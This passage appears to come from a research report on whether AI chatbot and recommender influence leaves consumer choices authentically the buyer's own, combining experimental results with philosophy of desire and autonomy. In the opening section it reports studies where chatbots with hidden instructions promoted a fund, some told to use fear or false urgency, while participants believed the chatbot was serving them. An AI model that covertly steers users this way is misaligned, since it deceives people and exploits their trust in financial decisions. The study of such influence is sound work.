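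A control group read cards that favoured one fund. Two other groups discussed the choice of fund with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one of the funds. For one of these groups, the researchers also told the model not to deceive people or invent information. For the other, they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

| Outcome | One-sided cards | Chatbot promoting a fund | Chatbot told to manipulate |
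|---|---|---|---|
| Already preferred the promoted fund and moved much further towards it | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Preferred the other fund and switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Risked some of a small bonus on the result | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked to speak to a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

Both chatbots had a significantly larger effect than the cards on every measure except the request for an adviser. The manipulative tactics significantly increased the effect only in the first row. Most of the influence was therefore present even when the chatbot had instructions not to deceive anyone. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the details, in which case some of these changes could reflect better understanding.

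Nor were the changes necessarily harmful. The chatbot promoted the steady fund to some people and the risky one to others, and neither was the wrong choice for everyone. The bonus, about a pound or a dollar, was supposed to double, stay the same or halve depending on past market results. If those outcomes were equally likely, a pound at risk would return about £1.17 on average, so risking it was reasonable. (In reality the researchers invested nothing, and told participants so afterwards.)

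Most participants did not know whose interests the chatbot served. The model was instructed to promote a fund that the researchers had picked, but when participants rated from 1 to 5 whether its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, the average was 3.8, with almost no difference between the two chatbots. People can be mistaken about an adviser in this way even when each piece of advice is true.

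### From books to loans

Salvi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their results extend to financial products. There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect. Their participants spent none of their own money and chose among books that many of them probably liked about equally. Someone borrowing 5,000 euros has more reason to compare offers, take time to decide and ask a friend. In Zac and Gal's experiment, where overspending cost participants money, the chatbot instructed to upsell raised spending by only a little over a euro.

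Other features of loans could make chatbots more persuasive. The most successful tactic in the bookshop was to cast doubt on the alternatives, and borrowers are less able than readers to judge whether the doubt is fair. Expensive credit also resembles one of the bad options in Sabour and colleagues' experiment, a product with a low initial price and fees that built up later. The people who most need advice about a payday loan may also have the least time to check that advice.

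Wu and colleagues showed that many models would recommend a harmful loan, but their study had no human borrowers. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people changed an imaginary investment plan after talking to a biased chatbot. These experiments don't measure how many people would take out a bad loan because a chatbot recommended it. Steering real borrowers into debt to find out would be unethical. Researchers could instead compare the loans people chose after using different versions of a real assistant, but only if the company running it gave them the records.

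## Authenticity as endorsing one's own desire

In the bookshop experiment, most of the people who had kept a book after a chatbot's sales pitch still wanted it once they knew which books were sponsored. One group of philosophical theories bases authenticity on this kind of approval, which philosophers call endorsement. On these theories, a choice is authentic when the person, on reflection, approves of the desire that produced it. Endorsement concerns the desire rather than the terms of the purchase, so a shopper can wish the headphones had been cheaper and still endorse wanting them.

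### First-order and second-order desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the basic theory in a 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Course notes from Pomona College give its main definitions:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as buy headphones.
- A person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act.
- A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
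- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to feel the desire for the drug but does not want to act on it.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict doesn't want to act on his craving, so he takes the drug against his will. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. He would take the drug whether or not he approved, but Frankfurt holds that he still takes it of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. The third addict never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", a term he also applies to animals and small children.

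The 1971 paper is about free will and what makes someone a person. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) applies similar ideas to authenticity. In this account, a desire presents someone with the problem of whether to accept it or treat it as an intruder, and does not automatically give her a reason to act. Desires that people accept become "authentic expressions of ourselves". People normally accept their desires, and can do so without effort or notice. Acceptance can even take the form of "weary resignation".

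Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, developed a similar theory with two differences. He defines autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them. A person can have that capacity without using it on every purchase. Dworkin also requires what Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, calls procedural independence: roughly, that nobody has subverted the person's reflection, for example by hypnosis.

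### Three buyers of the same headphones

Suppose three shoppers buy the 240-euro headphones after the same late-evening notification. The next day, one is glad about the purchase, one regrets it and one never thinks about it. The table shows when the desire would count as the shopper's own under each theory.

| Buyer | Frankfurt in 1971 | Frankfurt's later lectures | Dworkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad the next day | Her own, if she wanted to act on it when she paid | Her own, unless she was resisting it when she paid | Her own, unless somebody subverted her reflection |
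| Regretful the next day | Not her own, if she wanted it to lose | Not her own, if she was resisting it | Not her own, if she rejected it but could not change it |
| Never thinks about it | Neither hers nor against her will | Her own by default | Her own, if she was able to reflect on it |

Frankfurt's theory concerns each shopper's attitude when she acts, so her feelings the next day are only evidence. The regretful shopper may have been fighting the urge as she paid, like the unwilling addict, or she may have wanted the headphones wholeheartedly and found in the morning that they pinch her ears. The glad shopper may have given in to an urge she was resisting and then been pleasantly surprised. In that case, Frankfurt would say that she acted against her will, even though the purchase turned out well.

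### The dispute over persuasive advertising

Two philosophers applied this theory to advertising in the 1980s and reached opposite conclusions. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, discusses a television commercial for a hair dye that makes a man with a greying beard suddenly want to look young again. The argument that such desires usually belong to the consumer runs roughly as follows:

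1. A desire is a person's own if she wants to keep it and fulfil it.
2. People fully accept most of the desires that advertising gives them.
3. Most of the desires that advertising gives people are therefore their own.

Under the first premise, a desire can come from outside the person. Arrington, borrowing a point from the economist Friedrich von Hayek, notes that people also get their desires for music, art and knowledge from their culture. The evidence for the second premise is that consumers often buy the same product repeatedly "without regret or remorse".

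Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire*, replies that this standard is too low. Crisp has no objection to an advertisement that tells a shopper about a clothes sale, where she then buys a jacket because she likes its colour and style. The target is "persuasive" advertising, which works through repetition, subliminal messages or links between a product and unconscious desires for power, status or sex. The argument is roughly this:

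1. A desire is a person's own only if she would accept it knowing how it arose.
2. Many people strongly want not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason.
3. Persuasive advertising manipulates people in that way.
4. People who knew this would therefore reject the desires that it gave them.
5. Those desires are therefore not their own.

Arrington asks whether people accept their desires, while Crisp asks whether they would still accept them if they knew where the desires came from. Repeat purchases are much weaker evidence of authenticity under Crisp's test. As Crisp points out, a customer who keeps coming back may only show how well the advertising works.

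Crisp's third premise needs evidence about how advertising works, and one of the main examples is unreliable. Both philosophers mention a New Jersey cinema that supposedly sold more ice cream by flashing messages too briefly for the audience to notice. Aylsworth reports that nobody has replicated the result and that the original study was a hoax. The story can still serve as a thought experiment, but it does not show that ordinary advertisements can influence people this way.

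The fourth premise is also doubtful, because people can dislike how they came to want something and still accept wanting it. The readers who still wanted their books after learning about the sponsorship may be an example. Still wanting a book does not refute the premise, because Crisp expects people to go on craving the ice cream while no longer accepting the craving. But the example does mean that critics need more than the fact of manipulation to show that people would disown what they want. Crisp adds that people who do not mind manipulation ought to mind it, and that their indifference may itself be a sign of manipulation. That reply makes the theory very hard to test, since it would count both objecting and not objecting as support.

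Crisp's argument about control is stronger than Arrington's. Arrington holds that advertisers control a purchase only if they intend to supply every missing condition for it, and that they normally rely on desires the customer already has. Crisp imagines an evil genius who puts electrodes in a man's brain and uses his unconscious desire for power to make him dance a jig. The man thinks he is dancing because he likes dancing. The genius controls him, even while relying on a desire the man already had. Likewise, a shop cannot defend its payday message just by pointing out that the shopper already liked headphones.

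### Clicks and what people want to want

Unlike a television commercial, which was the same for everyone, a recommender system learns from each person's behaviour. Brown argues that current systems still often fail to offer people what they endorse wanting, because behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires.

Brown's account of authenticity has two parts, volitional alignment and self-understanding. Volitional alignment, an idea from Frankfurt, means acting on desires that one reflectively endorses. Self-understanding means knowing what those desires are, or knowing oneself well enough to form good ones. In Brown's example, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents but would rather be a painter. She lacks volitional alignment because she does not endorse the desire she acts on by going to work. She may also lack self-understanding until a colleague asks whether she always saw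 herself as a lawyer.

Brown's article is mainly about social media, but its argument about clicks carries over to shops. Suppose a shopper spends twelve seconds on a page about headphones. She may:

- want headphones and be happy to see more of them;
- have stopped at a striking photograph without caring about the product;
- be trying to spend less and wish the shop would stop showing her such things;
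- have looked away from the phone because somebody spoke to her.

The shop's software records twelve seconds in every case. Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that actions alone do not reveal what people prefer. Someone watching a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

Brown cites experimental evidence that people's behaviour can depart from what they want for themselves. Hunt Allcott and colleagues let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them to the end of the experiment. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. The study measured screen time rather than spending, but a shopper could want similar protection from her own late-night purchases.

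Brown's conclusion that recommender systems create misalignment "by design" is too strong as a general claim, because a system that cannot detect second-order desires will still satisfy them whenever they agree with first-order ones. A shopper who has been saving for headphones since the spring is glad to be shown them. The problem arises when the two conflict. If a shopper who has resolved to pay her rent first keeps opening the headphones page she is trying to avoid, the software responds to each visit by showing her more headphones.

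### Learning about oneself from recommendations

Recommendations can also help people understand themselves. Brown describes Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, who notices a lot of content for LGBTQ+ people in his feed. This leads him to think about a part of himself that he had largely stopped thinking about. The BBC journalist Ellie House reported a similar experience after Netflix and Spotify recommended stories and music about women who love women.

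The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people give up responsibility for making up their own minds if they rely on an algorithm to learn what they feel. Brown replies that Hao and House treated the software's recommendations as a prompt for questions that only they could answer, rather than simply deferring to it.

A bigger danger is that users may misunderstand why a system shows them certain content. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees content aimed at conservative Muslim women and concludes that her own behavior must still resemble theirs. She distances herself from her family, although the system may have chosen the content only because of where she lives.

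Brown therefore recommends systems that users can control and that explain their choices. A platform could ask people what they want to see, let them choose among outside ranking services, or let them give instructions in conversation, such as telling a shopping app to hide headphones until the rent is paid. An explanation should also say what "users like you" means, since Farah would draw different conclusions depending on whether it referred to her behaviour or her neighbourhood.

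Both remedies have limits. Many users ignore the controls they already have, and complex models are hard to explain. Too much control could also prevent the surprises that taught House something about herself. Brown suggests that systems could keep making such comparisons and report them to users. For example, a shop could use the records behind its payday message to show the shopper that she buys most on paydays. But a full explanation might require the shop to admit that it put the more expensive headphones first because they earn it a higher margin, and it has little reason to volunteer that.

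### The regress of higher-order desires

Klenk and Hancock ask where an endorsement comes from, and the same question applies to second-order desires. If a second-order desire makes the desire for headphones the shopper's own, that second-order desire seems to need approval from a third-order one, and so on without end.

Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series with a decisive commitment to one of her desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes the philosopher Gary Watson's 1975 objection that this is arbitrary, because the person is merely refusing to let the questions continue. Frankfurt later admitted that his idea of a decisive commitment was "terribly obscure".

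Holton explains in *Free Will XII* that Frankfurt's next answer compared reflection to checking a sum. Someone who has checked a sum and is confident of the answer can stop without being arbitrary, even though she could check it again. Similarly, a shopper can stop asking whether she really wants the headphones once she sees no reason for doubt. But a sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone is confident of it. It is less clear what a shopper could get right or wrong about her own desire, so her confidence may show only that she has stopped asking.

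The later idea of acceptance by default avoids the regress more simply. On this view, a desire is the shopper's own unless she resists it, so she does not need a higher desire in favor of it. This makes authenticity easier to achieve, but also easier for a seller to produce, because the seller only has to keep her from feeling any resistance.

### Approval that the seller produced

A shop could try to create both the desire and her approval of it. Its app might send her articles about how good sound helps people concentrate, then follow the purchase with a message saying that she deserved a treat. If this worked, she would want the headphones and be glad that she wanted them.

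*Disputing Autonomy*, a 2008 paper, calls Frankfurt's theory structural and Dworkin's procedural, and treats them as different answers to the regress. A structural theory concerns how a person's attitudes fit together. Frankfurt accepts that the origin of those attitudes therefore does not matter: "What counts is our current effort to define and to manage ourselves". Applied to shops, which the paper does not discuss, this means that the shopper's approval would make the desire her own even if the shop had engineered it. That is hard to believe if the engineering was thorough enough.

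Dworkin can reject a consumer's approval of her own desire if someone produced that approval by subverting her reflection, but he then has to say which influences subvert reflection and which merely inform it. Advertising may also shape approval of much more than a single purchase. Aylsworth describes Richard Lippke's argument that advertising promotes uncritical acceptance of a whole consumer lifestyle. If so, we should expect people to approve of the particular desires that go with it. Replying to a related argument by Andrew Sneddon, Anne Cunningham warns that if autonomy required questioning life's deepest assumptions, only a few people would have it. By that standard, a Catholic who seldom questions her upbringing would also lack autonomy.

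One way to avoid both extremes is to ask whether the shopper would still approve of her desire if she knew roughly what the shop did and had time to think about it calmly. If she would, the shop's influence does not make the desire alien to her, but if she would disown it, her present approval counts for less.

Aylsworth uses a test of this kind, based on a theory that looks at a desire's history, and argues that some hidden influence would pass. For example, Samantha has failed to quit smoking and goes to a hypnotist, who succeeds by exploiting an unconscious fear. She may be happy to accept this method because she asked for help. By contrast, Maya buys things she does not need after a social media site uses her profile to stoke fears she is unaware of. Aylsworth thinks that Maya would reject the resulting desires if she knew how they arose, and that most persuasive advertising is closer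 to her case.

This is the most convincing version of the endorsement view, but it is hard to apply. A shopper might approve of her purchase after ten minutes' thought, then disown it after a weekend reviewing her bank statements. She would also judge her desire by values that earlier advertising may have helped to form. Aylsworth requires only minimally rational reflection without self-deception. Ordinary consumers can realistically meet this lower standard, but some will meet it even though sellers produced their approval.

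### Impulse buying and purchases that nobody reflects on

Most people never reflect on a desire for a phone cable. If authenticity required a second-order volition about each purchase, much of everyday shopping would be neither authentic nor inauthentic. Frankfurt's default acceptance easily avoids this problem, as does a test of what the person would think if she reflected.

Arrington argues that someone who acts out of habit or on impulse still acts voluntarily if she would have done otherwise had she been aware of a good reason to. Arrington's example of compulsion is a man who buys a sports car while fully aware that his family will go hungry. A shopper who would have closed the app if she had remembered the rent is therefore acting voluntarily. But her choice may conflict with what she endorses, because the app reached her when the rent was not on her mind.

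A person can also endorse her desire to buy something without thinking it is the best use of her money. Holton discusses Watson's point that people can freely do something merely because it is fun. Someone who buys silly sunglasses on holiday may know she does not need them and be entirely happy to have bought them on a whim. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt's later work moved towards an ideal of psychic health, in which people identify wholeheartedly with what moves them, but it would be absurd to hold every small purchase to that ideal.

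Default acceptance is less convincing for a loan than for a cable. A cable affects almost nothing else the shopper cares about, so she has little to object to. A year of repayments may conflict with her plans to move house or change jobs, and her failure to object during a three-minute checkout is weak evidence that she accepts the conflict. "Weary resignation" is also a problem, because on Frankfurt's later view, a man who has given up fighting his late-night borrowing, and shrugs that he is hopeless with money, has made the desire his own. It seems more accurate to say he has stopped resisting a desire he still does not endorse.

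On the endorsement view, therefore, a purchase is not inauthentic just because it was quick. If the shopper who has been saving since the spring buys the headphones in three seconds, she acts on a desire she has endorsed for months. The shopper who resolved to pay the rent first, and still thinks that was right, acts against what she endorses even if she spends an hour deciding. The shopper who had not thought about headphones for years is delighted with them a year after buying them. Frankfurt would count her desire as her own if she accepted it at the time of the purchase.

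The view is least helpful in the case of the shopper who would have bought the 160-euro pair if it had been listed first. She endorses her desire for headphones, and when she paid, she also endorsed her desire for the more expensive pair. If she later learned about the cheaper one, she could object to what the shop had shown her without rejecting any desire she had acted on.

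## Authenticity as a matter of how the desire arose

If a shop produced both a shopper's desire and her approval of it, her approval is weak evidence that the desire is her own. In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun (1999) concludes that higher-order desires can never guarantee that a choice is the person's own, because indoctrination may have produced them too. Hyun instead requires that the person's values developed without coercion or manipulation.

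That requirement is plausible, but philosophers disagree about whether a payday message manipulates anyone, so it cannot be used to show that such a message makes a purchase inauthentic. A theory of this kind needs an independent account of which ways of acquiring a desire are acceptable. It also has to allow for people learning most of what they want from others. Two economists argued about this decades before online shops existed.

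### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that sellers create

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, attacked the idea that a rich society urgently needs to produce more goods. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Producing more goods is urgent only if people's wants for them are urgent.
2. A person's want is urgent only if it is "original with himself", and not if production itself creates it.
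3. As a society grows richer, production creates more and more of the wants it satisfies.
4. Producing more is therefore less urgent than it seems.

Production creates wants both passively, when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising. Galbraith calls this the "dependence effect" and argues that we can't defend production by pointing to wants that production itself creates.

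Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). That argument also fits into four steps:

1. Apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn to want nearly everything they want.
2. If a want mattered less because production had created it, the want for literature would matter little, since nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them.
3. The want for literature matters a great deal.
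4. A want therefore does not matter less just because production created it.

This refutes Galbraith's second premise as it stands. Hayek accepts much of the third, agreeing that people often find out what they want by looking at shop displays, advertisements and their neighbours' purchases. But he denies that a particular producer can deliberately determine what particular consumers want, because producers compete with each other and consumers also learn from one another. He concedes that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if producers could do this. The disagreement is therefore about whether a seller can determine what someone will want or is only one influence among many.

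A recommender system weakens the competition that Hayek relied on, because it controls which rival products a shopper sees first. But the measured effects fall well short of determining what people want. In the bookshop experiment, for instance, nearly four in ten people chose a book that the persuasive chatbot was not promoting.

If Hayek is right that learned wants can be a person's own, the history view has to distinguish good ways of learning to want something from bad ones.

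### Asking whether the person would reject the process

The philosopher John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, also starts from the fact that nobody is self-made. The paper offers three conditions for a desire to be autonomous, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. In simpler words:

- The person did not resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
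- Her lack of resistance did not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman later reformulated the test to ask whether a person would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how it arose. Killmister, in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, gives the example of someone who wants a slice of cheesecake. If she would disown the desire on learning that a hypnotist had implanted it, the desire is not autonomous.

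Crisp assumed that most people would reject a desire that came from manipulation, but Christman leaves that judgment to each person. Christman argues that for any process critics say destroys autonomy, one can imagine someone who wants her choices to arise that way. For instance, an investor might ask a friend to nag her until she saves, and be grateful for every message.

The standard objection is that thorough manipulation would also make its victim approve of the process that formed her desires. Killmister gives a partial defence. Someone indoctrinated on one subject can still use her other values to judge what she was taught. Someone indoctrinated on every subject has no other values to judge by, and critics who insist that her real self lies elsewhere assume a self that existed before any social influence.

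Killmister would still make the test stricter. The person must positively endorse the desire, and must continue to endorse it once she knows its origin and relevant facts about the world, including the influencer's motives. Someone hypnotised into liking hypnosis might go on feeling good about it, but she would have reasons to distrust the feeling. Killmister also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so a desire could be partly a person's own.

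### Values implanted overnight

Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* tests these theories with an imaginary case, which Killmister retells. Ann is a philosopher who devotes herself to her work, while her colleague Beth prefers a more rounded life. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has her brain secretly altered until her values match Ann's. The two women now have the same attitudes and approve of them equally, yet Beth's devotion to work does not seem to be her own. If so, a theory based only on their present attitudes is incomplete.

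Mele's explanation is that Beth's new values are "compelled". Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, gives Mele's two central conditions for this. The person acquired the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life, and as a result she is practically unable to shed it. Mele makes an exception if she arranged the bypassing herself, or if she has other values that nobody implanted and that support the new one.

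Frankfurt holds that a desire's origin is irrelevant, so he would judge Beth's devotion the same way as Ann's. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, defends a similar view of blame. He discusses a case in which manipulators give a woman the values of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then maliciously injures someone, it is reasonable to blame her, because her act expresses ill will wherever that ill will came from.

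That may be right about blame, but it does not settle whether the choice is authentic. If an investor gambles away the rent, her partner can reasonably be angry with her even if she learned to gamble from an app, and might consistently add that she was not like this before she installed it.

In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) holds only that certain kinds of history prevent a person from being responsible. Mele hesitates to require a history of the right kind because of an imaginary being called Athena, who springs into existence with a full set of beliefs and values and can shed any of them at will. If Athena is possible, she might be responsible for the first thing she does, even though she has no history. Under a similar rule for authenticity, the shopper who had not thought about headphones for years would not have an inauthentic desire merely because it was new.

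### Two investors with the same habits

We can test the same theories on a more ordinary pair of investors, Clara and Dana. Every morning, each checks the same list of companies and buys 100 euros' worth of any share that fell by at least 5 per cent the day before. Both enjoy doing this and are glad they want to.

Clara formed the habit after a year of reading about markets, whereas Dana formed hers during a year of notifications. Dana's app sent an alert whenever a share on her list dropped by 5 per cent, and one tap took her to the "buy" button. At first she bought on impulse, and later she began to look forward to the alerts. She has since switched them off, but she still has the habit. Her story is realistic, since Moss found that Robinhood's alerts about falling prices mostly prompted customers to buy.

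| Theory | Clara's habit | Dana's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Her own | Her own |
| Christman | Her own, unless she would disown it on reviewing how it arose | Her own, unless she would disown it on learning how the alerts shaped it |
| Killmister | Her own to the extent that her approval survives the facts | Less her own if her approval would not survive learning the firm's motives |
| Mele | Not compelled | Compelled only if the alerts bypassed her judgement and she is practically unable to stop |

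Dana probably passes Mele's test. Her app's alerts influenced her through messages she read and purchases she decided on, not through anything like secret brain surgery, and she can probably give up the habit. Someone addicted to trading might fail the test, but most app users would not.

Under Christman's test, whether Dana's desire is authentic depends on what she would say if she learned that the firm earns money when she trades and kept the alerts because people bought after reading them. She may feel that somebody trained her, or she may not mind. Weimer objects that her answer depends on her present state of mind. If a year of alerts has also made her relaxed about alerts, her desire will pass the test even though its authenticity is questionable.

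In practice, Clara and Dana would seldom be so alike. Clara could explain why buying after a fall might make sense and when it would not. If Dana could say only that it feels like a bargain, one could tell them apart without knowing how either started. Much of what seems wrong with a bad history may therefore be visible in its results, such as false beliefs or a habit that does not change when the facts do.

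Whether a desire is autonomous can also depend on what happens after it arises. Weimer discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction researcher who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous, but she cannot get rid of the desire. She developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. The same could happen to Clara if she came to think her habit was unwise but could not stop.

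A desire that somebody else prompted can become a person's own, as long as she can examine and change it. If Dana now read what Clara has read, dropped the purchases that made no sense and kept the rest for good reasons, it would be strange to still call her choices inauthentic because alerts first prompted them.

### When a score replaces the reason for saving

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a European holiday who would not go to the opera because it would add too few steps to their Fitbit counts. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when a person has rich or still-forming values, her surroundings offer her a simplified version of them, and that version comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own life.

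Suppose an investor has 29,000 euros and needs 30,000 by next summer for a deposit on a flat. A savings account paying 4 per cent would give her 30,160 euros, which is enough. But her trading app ranks her against her friends by annual return, and 4 per cent would leave her near the bottom. To climb the ranking, she puts everything into a share that is equally likely to gain or lose 30 per cent. She will end up with either 37,700 euros or 20,300, so she now has only an even chance of having the deposit, which the savings account would have guaranteed.

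If asked, she might still say she was saving for a flat. Nguyen would call this "application capture", in which people describe their values as before but act according to the metric. A streak of weekly purchases can work the same way when somebody buys shares she does not want in order to keep it going.

A person can use a score without being captured by it. Someone might use a streak to get into the habit of saving, check every few months whether it is helping her reach her goal, and ignore it when money is short. She is using the score as a proxy and still decides according to her own values.

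Nguyen cites research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on American law schools. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants often compared the schools' missions and considered what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to want only a place at the highest-ranked school that would admit them. This is good evidence that rankings can change people's aims. The leaderboard trials each lasted a single session, so they could not show whether seeking a high rank replaces an investor's other aims over a year of trading.

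Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana apply the idea of value capture to consumers who adopt values from manipulative marketing without reflecting on them. Nguyen's own account also includes people who knowingly choose to be captured. Nguyen argues that capture is harmful because institutions need metrics that work the same way for everybody, and a mass-produced value is unlikely to fit a particular person. In an earlier version of the paper, Nguyen argued that capture also violates autonomy, but abandoned that argument after feminist criticism of idealised pictures of autonomy and is now undecided. Value capture is thus better evidence that an investor's aims suit her badly than that they are not her own.

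### Preferences that adapt to poor options

A desire can have a suspicious history even if nobody has tried to influence it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster considers the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. They change without the person noticing to match what is available, unlike the desires of someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. A tenant who has been refused a mortgage by every bank might similarly conclude that she never wanted to own a home.

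One difficulty is that giving up unattainable desires is often sensible. Someone who stops wanting a yacht because she can't afford one is not being inauthentic. Another is that outsiders may be too quick to decide whose contentment is false. The philosopher Diana Meyers, whom Killmister quotes, complains that theories of autonomy which build in particular values "promiscuously stigmatize women as victims". Meyers is not writing about Elster, but telling the tenant that she cannot really be happy renting also risks stigmatizing her as a victim.

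A change in desire need not come with a false belief. The fox is wrong about the grapes, but the person who gave up on the yacht need not be wrong about anything. If the tenant has persuaded herself that all home-owners are miserable, she has a mistake to correct. If she has just come to like her flat, her preference can be her own even though it began with a refusal.

Software can also make someone adapt to a limit that does not exist. A shopper who always sees expensive headphones first may come to think of 240 euros as a normal price. Unlike the tenant, she could have bought cheaper headphones all along, and she has good reason to reconsider when she finds out.

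### Whether there was an earlier desire to distort

All these theories seem to assume that people's desires exist before anyone interferes with them. Brown cites the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people construct some preferences only when a question requires them to. Much of the evidence comes from gambles. Suppose one bet offers a 90 per cent chance of 10 euros, and another offers a 10 per cent chance of 90 euros. Each is worth 9 euros on average. Many people choose the first bet over the second, but ask a higher price to sell the second. If they had a settled preference, they should favour the same bet both times.

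A sceptic can turn this into an argument against the history view:

1. An influence can distort a desire only if the person already had a desire for it to distort.
2. Shoppers often have no preference between products until somebody asks them to choose.
3. In those cases, no influence can distort what they want.

The second premise fits much of the evidence about shopping. Most readers in the bookshop experiment preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen. The shopper who bought the 240-euro headphones because they were listed first may have had no preference between the two pairs before she opened the app. In that case the shop did not overrule her preference, and a different order would have produced a different preference that was no more her own.

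The argument is also a problem for Christman's test, because if people construct preferences when asked, they may construct endorsements in the same way. Whether Dana would disown her habit may depend on how someone describes the alerts to her. She might object if a journalist called them manipulation, but not if a friend called them reminders.

However, the first premise is too strong. A false low-stock warning can corrupt how a shopper forms a preference even if she had none before, just as forged evidence can corrupt a jury's verdict even though the jury had none before the trial.

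The second premise also applies to fewer choices than it seems to. A shopper may have no preference between two pairs of headphones but still firmly intend to pay her rent before buying either. The more a purchase affects her existing plans, the more an influence can distort. A loan that uses up next year's savings can conflict with many of those plans, while a phone cable conflicts with almost none.

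Some ways of constructing a preference are also better than others. Brown accepts that people partly create their own preferences, but argues that doing this well requires self-knowledge, which often comes from other people. In Brown's example, a mother asks her son, who wants to be an oncologist, how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. He may have had no answer before she asked, but her question helps him form a preference that reflects what the work is like. A friend could do the same for a borrower by asking how she would make her repayments in a month when her car broke down.

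Nguyen draws another standard from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. People try out a goal, notice whether living by it leaves them interested or bored, and adjust it. Nguyen was miserable trying to climb ever harder routes and flourished after switching to elegant ones. By this standard, the shopper who is still delighted with her headphones a year later has some evidence that her sudden desire was good for her. Someone who takes out a five-year loan gets this evidence only once changing her mind has become expensive.

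The sceptic is right about one kind of case, in which two products suit a shopper equally well and nobody has misled her or interfered with her plans. Her own desires don't favour either product, so if she picks one because of the order of the list, her choice is no less authentic than if she had tossed a coin, even though the shop may have steered her.

### Parents, friends and ordinary advertising

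A history test that ruled out every outside influence would rule out parenting first. Parents shape children who cannot yet assess what they hear, and the results can last for life. Killmister raises this objection to Mele's test with the example of Julie, whose parents taught her as a small child that a woman's worth does not depend on her looks, and who now cannot shed the belief. She could try to justify it with her adult reasoning, but her parents instilled her respect for reasons and evidence in the same way. Mele's test therefore seems to imply that Julie lacks autonomy when she acts on the belief, which cannot be right. The same would apply to someone whose parents taught her never to borrow for things she could save for.

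Killmister's own test avoids this result, because Julie would probably still endorse the belief if she knew why her parents taught it to her. The test also does not exempt families. Parents who frightened a child so badly about poverty that she can never enjoy spending money might fail the test if, as an adult, she would disown the fear once she saw where it came from.

Desires that come from friends often count as authentic for a different reason. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend, who expected Nguyen's taste to develop from that starting point and would have been disappointed if Nguyen still valued exactly the same things in jazz ten years later. A shop's automated recommendations come with no such expectation, although a shopper can still use them as a starting point. And unlike the platform in Graff's concert example, a friend does not usually time an invitation for when someone's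 mood makes them most likely to accept.

Companies use both algorithms and ordinary advertising, such as billboards, to make a profit. Most people know roughly what a billboard is for and still want some of what they see on one, so those desires pass Christman's test. Personalised software differs in degree because it has more ways to produce a desire that the person would disown if she knew how it arose. It can choose when to prompt her, try again after a refusal and learn from the result. But if an app reminds someone of a sale she asked to hear about, she would have no reason to disown the resulting desire.

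The test therefore cannot justify condemning sales algorithms as a class, and it should not, because a parent or a friend can do more damage than an app. It can justify condemning a particular influence on someone if somebody can find out what she would think of it. Finding that out is harder with software than with people. Julie can remember what her parents told her, or ask them, but Dana does not know why the app sent her an alert on one day and not another. The firm's records may show which messages she opened and what she bought, but not what she would have wanted without the messages.

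## Measuring whether a choice reflects what the buyer wants

A randomised trial can show what customers would have bought without a particular influence, which a shop's sales records cannot. But the trial does not show what customers think of their purchases. Evidence about authenticity has to cover both, and researchers have found the influence on purchases much easier to measure than customers' opinions of them.

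### How many buyers an influence moved

In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2 per cent of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot argued for sponsored books, compared with 22.4 per cent of those using an ordinary search page. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the search group's choices show roughly what the chatbot users would have chosen with a search page.

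The sales talk may have drawn some people to sponsored books and put others off. If *m* is the percentage it drew in and *d* the percentage it put off, then

*m* − *d* = 61.2 − 22.4 = 38.8

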